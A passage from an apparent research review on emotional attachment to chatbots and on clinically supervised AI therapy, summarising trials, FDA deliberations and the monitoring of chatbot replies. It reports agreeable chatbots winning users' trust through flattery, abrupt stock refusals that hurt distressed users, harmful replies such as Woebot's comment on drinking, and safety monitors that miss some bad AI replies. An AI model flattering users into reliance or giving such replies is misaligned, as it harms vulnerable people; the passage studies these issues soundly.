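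The main weakness of this evidence is that participants' attachment was mild. Participants also rated their own sadness and talked to the chatbot on a schedule the researchers set. Without that schedule, some would probably have stopped after a week, and others might have talked for hours.

### Trust, disclosure and acting on advice

Warmth has only a small effect on disclosure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth raised people's comfort with sharing personal information by about 2.5 points out of 100, and the average across all versions of the chatbot was already 68. People seem willing to tell a chatbot private things without feeling any bond with it.

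Other features of a chatbot also affect disclosure. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), users disclosed more deeply to a chatbot that shared things about itself. In the 2026 paper's own study of 354 Americans who used chatbots for support, the option to delete what they had written increased their willingness to confide the most.

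A user who hides an eating disorder may get less safe advice about food, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so disclosure is not always a risk. The harm from disclosure is more obvious when a company leaks or misuses what people have shared.

It is also unclear whether attachment comes before trust. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but measured trust only at the end of the study. The trust could have come first, or the two could have grown together.

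Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence on advice. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the neutral or challenging one.

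They also came closer to treating the chatbot like friends and family as a source of advice, with a gap in preference 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of this difference, while feeling more certain did not explain it. The chatbot's influence seems to have come more from the relationship than from persuading people they were right.

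This does not yet show that attachment makes bad advice more dangerous. The researchers varied how much the chatbot agreed, not how attached people were, and they measured intentions instead of actions. Someone can love a relative and ignore all their medical advice, and may do the same with a chatbot. A direct test could give attached and unattached users the same harmless but poor suggestion, such as a slower route to work, and count how many in each group follow it.

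### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They measured both loneliness and time spent with other people, so the trial provides evidence on whether chatbots displace human contact.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They asked for a minimum amount of time but did not otherwise control how long people talked. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes.

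| Difference between participants | How it arose | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Random assignment | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Random assignment | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| More time per day | Participants' own choice | Higher | Higher |
| More trust in the chatbot | Participants' own view | No significant link reported | Higher |

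People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer also spent less time with others. This is the result most relevant to whether chatbots displace human contact, but it is a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one raised or lowered loneliness overall. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the four weeks, which the paper says could reflect holidays or the season.

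The randomised results need care too. Voice users scored about 0.1 points lower than text users on the five-point dependence scale, after the researchers adjusted for daily usage time. But being assigned to voice led people to talk for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for usage time can therefore distort the comparison, because voice and text users who talk for the same time may differ in other ways.

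Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised reliance by nearly 9 points out of 100, which seems to conflict with the result for personal topics, but the two trials used different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with political ones, which offer little advice to rely on. Fang and colleagues compared conversations about assigned personal questions, such as what someone was grateful for, with conversations about whatever people chose to discuss. Fang and colleagues also measured dependence in a way that was closer to needing the chatbot than to using its advice.

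Few of the 981 people in the trial were strongly dependent. After the first week, their average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The trial is therefore better evidence about ordinary users than about the small group who might suffer most.

### Distress can come before dependence

If lonely or depressed people turn to chatbots, their dependence could result from their distress. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether distress leads to dependence on AI and whether dependence leads to distress. In spring and autumn 2022, 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13 answered the same questions about depression, anxiety and dependence on AI.

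Adolescents who were more depressed or anxious in spring tended to be more dependent on AI in autumn, even after accounting for their earlier dependence. The standardised effects were 0.10 for depression and 0.08 for anxiety. The effects of earlier dependence on later depression and anxiety were both 0.02 and not statistically significant. Using AI to escape problems or avoid being alone partly explained the link, but using it for entertainment or information did not.

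These results come from older technology. The study's definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of the study period. Teenagers have much less reason to depend on an assistant that sets alarms than on a chatbot that discusses personal problems such as their parents' divorce.

The share of adolescents classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24%, but the study's threshold for dependence was also low. Anyone who averaged above 2 on a four-point scale counted as dependent, so someone who disagreed with four of the five statements and agreed with one would qualify with a score of 2.2.

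With only two surveys, the researchers also could not fully separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes longitudinal evidence on adolescents as especially limited, so there is little other evidence to compare with this study.

Even if distress comes first, attachment can still add risk, because the people most likely to become dependent would be those already struggling, for whom a bad reply matters most. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* is consistent with this, since it found that adolescents who reported emotional abuse were also more dependent on AI. The study surveyed them only once, so it cannot show what caused what.

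### Whether chatbots displace people

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), the longest study of companion users, surveyed 1,182 people on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. It surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively, shared more with them or treated them more as companions also spent less time with people in person. People who had less in-person contact reported lower well-being.

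This pattern fits displacement, but the researchers measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so users might have lost touch with friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. Heavier chatbot use at the start was not directly linked to well-being a year later. Only 37% of the original group answered the follow-up, and people who had become very isolated may have been more or less likely to do so.

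Taking AI away from users is a better test of cause. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The trial ran from May to July 2026 and used a browser extension to block 36 services.

The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and interacted with people in person more often. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. These effects are small. General well-being and emotional state did not change significantly.

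About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues instead of asking AI. A question about a recipe can lead to a phone call with one's mother, but that call may not happen if a chatbot answers first. AI can therefore displace human contact without any emotional attachment, which supports the fourth premise but weakens the claim that attachment is the cause.

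Participants knew how long they had to stop, which could have affected their answers. They had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to stop probably never joined. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction is reliable only if their data could explain who dropped out.

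Other trials found less displacement of human contact. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to an agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

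*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Together, these results suggest that chatbots can slightly reduce human contact, though not in every group or setting. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes dependence on chatbots and displacement of human contact as documented in some subgroups, but says that studies have not yet measured how much chatbots cause either one across the population.

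None of these trials tested whether friends became slower to notice a crisis. That part of the argument is plausible, because friends can see someone lose weight, miss work or stop answering the door, and a chatbot usually cannot. But people can see someone often and still not know that something is wrong. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody, though many of them presumably saw family or classmates every day.

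### Refusals, changes and shutdowns

An attached user can also suffer when the chatbot stops responding as expected. Ni and Yang propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for one version of this. A user describes a trauma to a chatbot that has seemed warm and attentive. The description triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot replies with a stock sentence saying it cannot continue. The user may take this as rejection, feel ashamed of having spoken and become less willing to ask anyone else for help.

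Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which counts as abandonment under professional ethics. People with a history of rejection or trauma may react most strongly. The idea also explains how a safeguard could work as designed and still hurt someone.

Ni and Yang acknowledge that their proposal is conceptual. Their main example is an anonymous post on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, by a user who felt that a chatbot empathised with them completely, until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. The user was distressed both before and after the warning, so the post cannot show how much harm the refusal added. A study could compare how people with different levels of attachment react to abrupt and gentler refusals of harmless requests. This would avoid exposing anyone in crisis to a reply expected to hurt them.

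As a remedy, Ni and Yang suggest a staged refusal. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis arises. If a safety rule then applied, it would acknowledge the user's distress, explain the limit in plain words and tell them they had done nothing wrong. It would offer a few options, such as a breathing exercise, help writing to a friend, or a call to a helpline, and plan the next step with the user.

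This staged response is kinder than a stock sentence, but it puts several rounds of reassurance before the emergency number, which someone in immediate danger needs at once. The last stage also invites the user to come back and keep building on their progress, which might strengthen the dependence that made the refusal painful.

Losing a chatbot may hurt more than a single refusal, because the user cannot go back to it. A company can close the service, or update the model so that the chatbot keeps its name but has a different personality. Kirk and colleagues mention circumstantial reports of distress after outages and changes to companion apps.

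The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some experimental support. Participants' sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high for them as a group as for people who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many. People may also say goodbye out of politeness.

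In contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI did not worsen people's emotional state. But those participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, had volunteered for the break and knew when it would end. A widower who talks to his chatbot every night would have no assurance of getting it back if the company closed. To measure the harm properly, researchers would need to survey attached users before a shutdown was announced, and few would know to do so in time.

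### The case for attachment

In human therapy, a stronger alliance between therapist and patient is associated with better outcomes, and trials of supervised chatbots now measure alliance too. Patients who trust a therapist may find it easier to say what is wrong and to keep trying exercises they dislike. A cold chatbot might lead to fewer unhealthy attachments, but people who would have benefited might stop using it. This argument for warmth is strongest when the bond supports an agreed treatment, and weaker for a companion chatbot with no purpose beyond the next conversation.

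Users also describe finding comfort in chatbots. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions about seeking emotional support from chatbots. People valued being able to talk at any hour, anonymously, without judgement and without burdening a friend. Some used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, which could bring them closer to other people. People in these discussions also raised concerns about dependence and about chatbots validating delusions, and sometimes challenged another user's reliance on AI.

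An analysis by Laestadius and colleagues, cited by Kwesi and colleagues, found that some Replika users became emotionally dependent on the chatbot in ways that resembled unhealthy human relationships. According to Fang and colleagues, this dependence often involves seeing the chatbot as having needs and emotions that the user must look after. A user who feels this way may keep talking to it out of guilt after the conversations stop helping.

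Forum posts are good evidence that these experiences occur, but not of how common they are. Researchers can also rarely check whether the writer slept, worked or saw friends, which they would need to know to tell attachment from dependence.

Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is also uncertain. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations more with the AI agents, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23. The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or serious harm.

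Other meta-analyses cover technology quite unlike today's chatbots. *Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups* (Sha, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) is based on a search that ended in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Nine of the 17 studies in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used physical robots. A robot in an older person's living room may help for reasons that do not apply to an app.

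Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood more than cold ones did immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over a month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

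A month of attachment to a chatbot probably does most people little lasting good or harm. The argument that attachment raises risk is more convincing for people who are already isolated or ill, but the trials included too few of them to measure the effect.

### What separates a useful bond from a harmful one

To judge whether a user's bond with a chatbot is harmful, it is more useful to look at what the bond leads the user to do than at how strong it is. Someone could love their chatbot and be fine, while another user who no longer enjoys theirs could be unable to stop using it.

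A useful bond with a chatbot should lead to more contact with other people, or at least not less. A chatbot can suggest that a user call a friend, but this may not be enough. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, about 23% of the text chatbot's messages reminded users of the value of human connection, a higher share than in either voice mode, yet text users were still slightly more dependent than voice users. Developers should therefore track whether users see more people, as well as how often the chatbot recommends it.

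The chatbot should also help users stop using it, or at least need it less. A patient being treated for panic might practise with the chatbot every day at first, then weekly, then alone. A company that charges a monthly subscription for a companion app has a financial reason to keep people using it. A planned week without the chatbot would show whether the user can cope, but someone else should be available in case the week goes badly.

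A therapist who has a good relationship with a patient can tell them that a plan is dangerous without destroying that relationship. If a chatbot keeps a user attached only by agreeing with them, that attachment makes the chatbot's mistakes harder to correct. User ratings won't reliably reveal this problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best.

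Finally, a company that invites users to become attached to a service should plan for how they will cope if it changes or closes. It could give them advance notice, let them keep their conversations and help them find other support. A month's warning and an introduction to a local bereavement group would not replace the chatbot for the widower, but he would have somewhere to go after losing it.

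## Clinically supervised therapeutic AI

Clinically supervised therapeutic AI relies on clinicians paying attention to patients' conversations with a chatbot. For example, a clinician might notice that a patient has started cancelling dinners to stay home with the chatbot, and could then phone him and change the treatment. But no clinician can read hundreds of patients' conversations in real time, so supervision usually combines human judgement with software that selects what the clinician sees.

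### The parts of supervision

Supervision has six parts, which the table gives in the order they usually affect a patient.

| Part | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening patients out | People whose known condition makes the chatbot too risky for them | People who hide a problem or develop one later |
| Limiting content | Diagnoses, medical advice and topics outside the treatment | Replies that follow every rule but are wrong for this patient |
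| Automatic risk detection | Messages that resemble known signs of danger | Subtle hints, silence and some of the chatbot's own mistakes |
| Alerts to a clinician | Detected cases that need human judgement | Cases the software did not detect, and alerts that staff ignore |
| Time allowed for a response | Danger that develops more slowly than staff respond | Harm in the minutes or hours before anyone acts |
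| Later review | Gradual decline, growing dependence and repeated errors | Emergencies that are over before anyone reads the transcript |

Screening can remove much of the risk before treatment starts. Limbic, a London company, offers Americans a telephone service called Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent gives therapy for depression or anxiety. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device...* (2026). SonderMind, whose app supplements human therapy or medication, excludes people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, MedTech Dive reports. But a screening interview assesses a patient only on the day it takes place, and someone who had no suicidal thoughts then may develop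 them later, for example after losing a job.

A trial of Woebot, whose earlier versions followed a script, shows how tightly developers can limit content. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which participants never wrote to the language model directly. Software first checked each message for signs of danger and irrelevant content. It then sent the message to the model with a set of rules, such as not diagnosing, and checked the reply before the participant saw it.

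These limits can stop a chatbot from recommending a drug, but they still allow replies that could encourage someone with an alcohol problem to drink. Woebot, for example, told a participant who felt "hungover" that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

Automatic detection is hard to judge from a single score. Limbic's system includes a detector for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or abuse of others. Innolitics reports that it had an F1 score of 0.69 on a set of 2,626 messages. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged messages that are truly risky, with recall (R), the share of risky messages that the detector flags:

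F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The published F1 score of 0.69 doesn't show how many risky messages the detector misses. If its precision and recall were both 0.69, it would miss 31 of every 100. If its recall were 0.90 and its precision 0.56, it would miss only 10, but 44% of its alerts would be false. The second detector would be safer if staff had time to check the false alarms. The score also covers only one component, so it is not the failure rate of the whole service.

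Monitoring software may be better at detecting that a patient is in danger than at detecting that a chatbot has responded badly. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a separate monitor, built on GPT-5, on 100 conversations that clinicians wrote for the test. The monitor flagged every conversation in which the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, even subtly. But it flagged only 74% of the conversations in which the AI therapist responded badly to such thoughts, and 68% of those in which the AI therapist was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate.

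The team at Rush University Medical Center that built the monitor also tested it, using a small number of invented conversations. If the monitor does detect patients' crises more reliably than the chatbot's mistakes, a service that relies on automatic alerts will be more likely to miss the mistakes.

Systems also differ in whom they alert. Woebot offered the user a list of helplines, while Limbic alerts a clinician, who can take over the treatment. Alerting a clinician is closer to supervision, but only if the clinician reads the alert. At a November 2025 meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). A committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" rule with too few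 staff. Chase Chick, whose company uses licensed counsellors to intervene in chats, replied that regulations must require enough staff for the number of users.

Response time matters most in an emergency. If a chatbot sends a harmful reply at 11 p.m. and a clinician is alerted a minute later but phones the patient at 11.20, the patient has been alone with the reply for 20 minutes. A clinician could instead approve every reply before the chatbot sends it, but few patients would keep using a chatbot that took ten minutes to answer each message. Unpacked lets patients check in at any hour, so its alerts are useful at 3 a.m. only if someone is on call.

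Reviewing transcripts after sessions becomes harder as a service grows. Suppose a clinician supervises 150 patients who each have two 20-minute sessions a week. At six minutes per transcript, reading all 300 takes 30 hours a week, which leaves little time to phone patients. She will probably read a sample or rely on software summaries, and could miss whatever these leave out.

### Therabot: a trial with close supervision

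Few studies have tested generative AI as a treatment on people over time. The systematic review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found ten studies of treatment support. Only four collected new data as participants used a system, and the other six used case descriptions or existing records.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, which Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. The laboratory first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but these models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. It then had experts write example dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy and trained Therabot on those. Dartmouth also ran and funded the trial.

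Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, published in *NEJM AI*. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

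After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal by National Elf Service. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Anxiety and concern about weight also improved more with Therabot.

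Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. That reduction is measured from their own earlier scores, so it includes improvement that would have happened anyway. People on the waitlist improved by about half as much without the chatbot. Jacobson compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but no group in this trial was assigned to a human therapist.

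Supervision of Therabot was unusually close. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that staff monitored all messages in near real time. If a classifier detected signs of crisis, the app offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. However, staff checked Therabot's replies only after it had sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply needed correcting.

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. Therabot did not necessarily cause the safety concerns, since people with depression may have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. The inappropriate replies were its own errors, and staff may have missed others.

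These errors were rare relative to the number of messages. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all, and staff made about one correction for every 2,000. That was still about one correction for every eight people assigned to the chatbot. At the same rates per person, a clinic with 1,000 patients would have to correct about 120 replies and respond to about 140 safety concerns over the same period.

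The trial measured the combined effect of Therabot and the people who monitored it, so it cannot show how patients would have fared if nobody had corrected 13 of its replies. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team must be able to intervene, "possibly right away".

Participants rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Jacobson said his team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". He later told the FDA's committee that some bond with a mental health tool is to be expected, and that a well-designed system should direct it towards treatment instead of companionship.

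### Trials against scripts and group therapy

Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist shows whether it is better than waiting, but not whether generative AI adds anything to older software. The Woebot trial examined whether it does. Woebot Health built the product and funded the trial, and all 15 of the paper's authors worked for the company at the time.

In October 2023, the company randomly assigned 81 adults to the generative version and 79 to a rules-based version. The two-week trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. The two groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with the chatbot. Users said the generative version described their problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rules-based version.

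The company recorded no serious adverse events, and no adverse events of any kind that it attributed to the software. Its classifier flagged possibly concerning language from 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the other group. The study team monitored adverse events during the trial but reviewed the generative version's text only afterwards. The trial therefore mainly tested content limits and automatic detection, with much less live human supervision than Therabot had.

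In that review, all 2,207 generated replies passed. To pass, a reply had to avoid medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. The "hungover" reply passed, as did three replies in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish, although the paper's discussion calls those three a "guardrail break". Passing does not mean that a clinician would have approved every reply.

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) summarises a larger trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*. Between April and October 2025, researchers randomly assigned 995 university students in psychological distress to a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and the researchers assessed the students again three months later.

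At 12 weeks, anxiety in the AI group was 2.17 points lower than in the group therapy arm and 2.15 points lower than in the waiting-list group, on a 21-point scale. Group therapy therefore appears to have reduced anxiety no more than waiting did in this trial, so the AI platform's advantage over it is weaker evidence than an advantage over effective therapy would be. The AI group also had less depression than the waiting-list group, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ significantly.

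Four of the 336 students in the AI group and five of the 331 in group therapy had a minor, temporary increase in distress. There were no serious adverse events. This comparison is valuable because human therapy can also upset people, and neither the Therabot nor the Woebot trial had a human therapy group. ReachMD does not name the platform's builder or funder. It also does not mention clinicians monitoring the conversations, so the low number of adverse events is not evidence that supervision prevented harm.

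### Limbic's voice agent

Limbic has moved from trials to routine care. On 27 August 2026, it began offering Unpacked to people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Patients receive cognitive behavioural therapy in scheduled 20-minute phone sessions and need neither a smartphone nor an internet connection. Limbic said in a press release carried by City AM that licensed clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can adjust or take over the treatment.

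The product wraps a general language model in what Limbic calls a cognitive layer. Before a patient's message reaches the model, the layer checks it for risk and sends an at-risk patient to a human instead. Otherwise, it estimates the patient's state of mind, chooses a therapeutic step and writes detailed instructions for the model. It then checks the model's draft before the voice agent speaks it.

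Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Limbic built the system, and its chief executive, Ross Harper, co-authored the paper. The researchers randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a live session with a licensed therapist, a language model alone or the same model with the cognitive layer. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The volunteers had concerns such as low mood or worry, but none reported being at risk of harming themselves.

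Twenty-two clinicians then rated transcripts on a standard scale of how well a therapist delivers cognitive therapy, without knowing who or what had conducted each session. The models with the layer averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and outscored the human therapists. About three-quarters of sessions with the layer exceeded a level that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. The volunteers rated the AI and human therapists about equally.

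This is good evidence that the layer improves a single conversation. But the scale measures skill that is visible in a transcript, not whether patients get better. The study also did not test a full course of treatment or the supervising clinicians, who are central to Limbic's case that Unpacked is safe.

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of an existing Limbic app. Of the users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure. The researchers did not randomly assign exposure, and the layer is most active in structured therapy sessions. People who complete more of those sessions may already be more motivated or less ill. Of the 8,920 users, 8,435 came from a public wellbeing app in North America, so they may differ from older Medicare patients with clinical depression.

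### Whether the FDA has authorised it

Limbic's entry into an FDA pilot does not mean that the agency has authorised Unpacked. The FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 in *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving patients' health. The FDA normally expects devices in that model to be authorised for that use, but it chooses not to enforce this requirement for companies in the pilot while they collect data on real patients.

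The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for their uses in the pilot. Limbic will have to seek authorisation later, and Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare enrollees* reports that the pilot's data should help it do so.

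Innolitics calls Unpacked "not FDA authorized (yet)" but infers that the FDA has accepted that there is enough clinical evidence to market it. That inference goes further than the FDA's own statement. The agency reserves the pilot for devices without "a potential for serious risk" to health, so selecting Unpacked suggests that it considered the risks acceptable under the pilot's conditions. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Still, a patient who hears that the FDA "selected" the service could easily mistake this for proof that it works.

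The payment model could help supervision because it gives Limbic a reason to help patients recover. But it could also weaken supervision. Harper told Fierce Healthcare that the model's rates are "pretty low" and that companies therefore need new ways to deliver care at scale. Limbic employs the supervising clinicians through its own medical group, so it decides how many patients each of them handles. That number and the time clinicians take to answer an alert would be better indicators of patients' safety than the label "supervised".

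### What the FDA's advisers said about prescribed therapy

At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical product with less supervision than Unpacked. A clinician would prescribe a chatbot to an adult with major depression who had refused human therapy, and the patient would use it alone at home. The advisers thought it could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in rural areas, and help identify those who needed more care.

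The advisory committee wanted a clinician to examine the patient before treatment begins, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). Drug use or a metabolic illness can cause symptoms that look like depression, and a chatbot might treat those symptoms for months without addressing the cause. Patient and clinician should agree in advance what to do if symptoms get worse, and the app could include a one-tap button for contacting help.

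The prescriber would also need to know how treatment was going. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the committee, said he would want feedback from the app, as he would from a therapist he had referred a patient to, because "I'm the one who wrote the prescription" (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). Without that feedback, the clinician would choose the patient but not supervise the treatment.

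The committee favoured studies with stronger comparisons than waitlists, few exclusions, and measures of how well patients function in daily life. It also wanted developers to report false negatives, the emergencies that a device fails to detect. Testing should begin with clinician oversight and reduce it in steps.

The committee was more worried about selling such a product over the counter. It would consider this only for people diagnosed with mild depression, and thought a chatbot that also made the diagnosis would be more dangerous. Omer Liran, another member, objected that the app would not call emergency services if a user might harm themselves, and that "it's just on the patient to seek help". For patients aged 21 and under, the members wanted clinicians to continuously oversee even a prescribed device, and wanted large trials involving child psychiatrists.

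Jacobson, who spoke at the meeting as a developer, warned the FDA against rigid rules that would limit such tools to one diagnosis or to prescription use. Many patients have several conditions, and people already use unregulated chatbots when they can't find care. He supported human oversight, expert-reviewed training data and monitoring after release, but wanted developers to test their own systems continuously while the FDA audited the process.

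### The discussion paper and evidence after release

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper ranks generative devices on a two-axis grid, by activity and by the consequences of error, and proposes three kinds of evidence. Innolitics describes these as benchmarking before clinical use, confirmation with real users or clinicians, and surveillance after release. Developers can use simulated patients in benchmarks to test thousands of conversations. But they cannot simply replay an old conversation to a new model, because a different reply would have changed what the patient said next.

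Innolitics classes Unpacked as a system that acts under a clinician's supervision and whose failure would have limited consequences. Innolitics thinks the consequences might rise to moderate if Limbic accepted the patients it now excludes. Screening patients can therefore lower a chatbot's risk category without changing its replies.

Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, as TEMPO already does. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had warned the agency's committee against this approach, arguing that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. The approach is easier to defend if clinicians can stop a treatment that is going wrong, but harder if the monitoring itself needs testing.

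Surveillance must also account for changes that the therapy company did not make, because its language model may belong to another firm. In the Limbic study, the four models differed in quality on their own but performed similarly with the layer, which suggests that a good layer can offset some of these changes. The developer can also agree with the FDA in advance on which updates it may make without a new review. ATA Action, a telehealth industry group, supports such agreements and wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

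### Does supervision make AI therapy safe?

None of these trials randomly assigned people to more or less supervision of the same chatbot. Therabot's staff probably prevented some harm by correcting bad replies, but nobody measured how much. Researchers could test this directly by giving every patient the same chatbot and emergency response, then randomly varying whether clinicians read non-emergency conversations daily or weekly. Similarly, the FDA's advisers said that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement.

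The trials were also short. Woebot's lasted two weeks and Therabot's eight, and even the student trial followed people for about six months. That is long enough to detect many crises but may be too short to see whether patients come to depend on a chatbot or relapse without it. Ray Dorsey, a member of the FDA's committee, wanted years of safety data from thousands of people before any over-the-counter sale.

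Researchers could follow the same patients for years as the AI model is updated, recording which version they used. Developers can object to long trials of a fixed version because models change quickly, and a five-year trial could be useless by the time it ended. Woebot Health's trial, for example, used a 2022 OpenAI model and was published in May 2025, long after newer models had replaced it.

Excluding high-risk patients from trials protects participants, but the results then apply only to people like those enrolled. Supervision matters most for patients who become suicidal during treatment, and a trial that screens out known risk will include few of them. Innolitics considers it sensible to start with lower-risk patients and widen access as evidence accumulates. Patricia Areán, a clinical trials specialist who addressed the committee, recommended including people with several conditions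 in later trials because such participants reflect real patients.

A service that turns someone away should also refer them to human care. Otherwise, they may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that no clinician monitors, and the service's safety record may improve because it excludes any harm that happens there.

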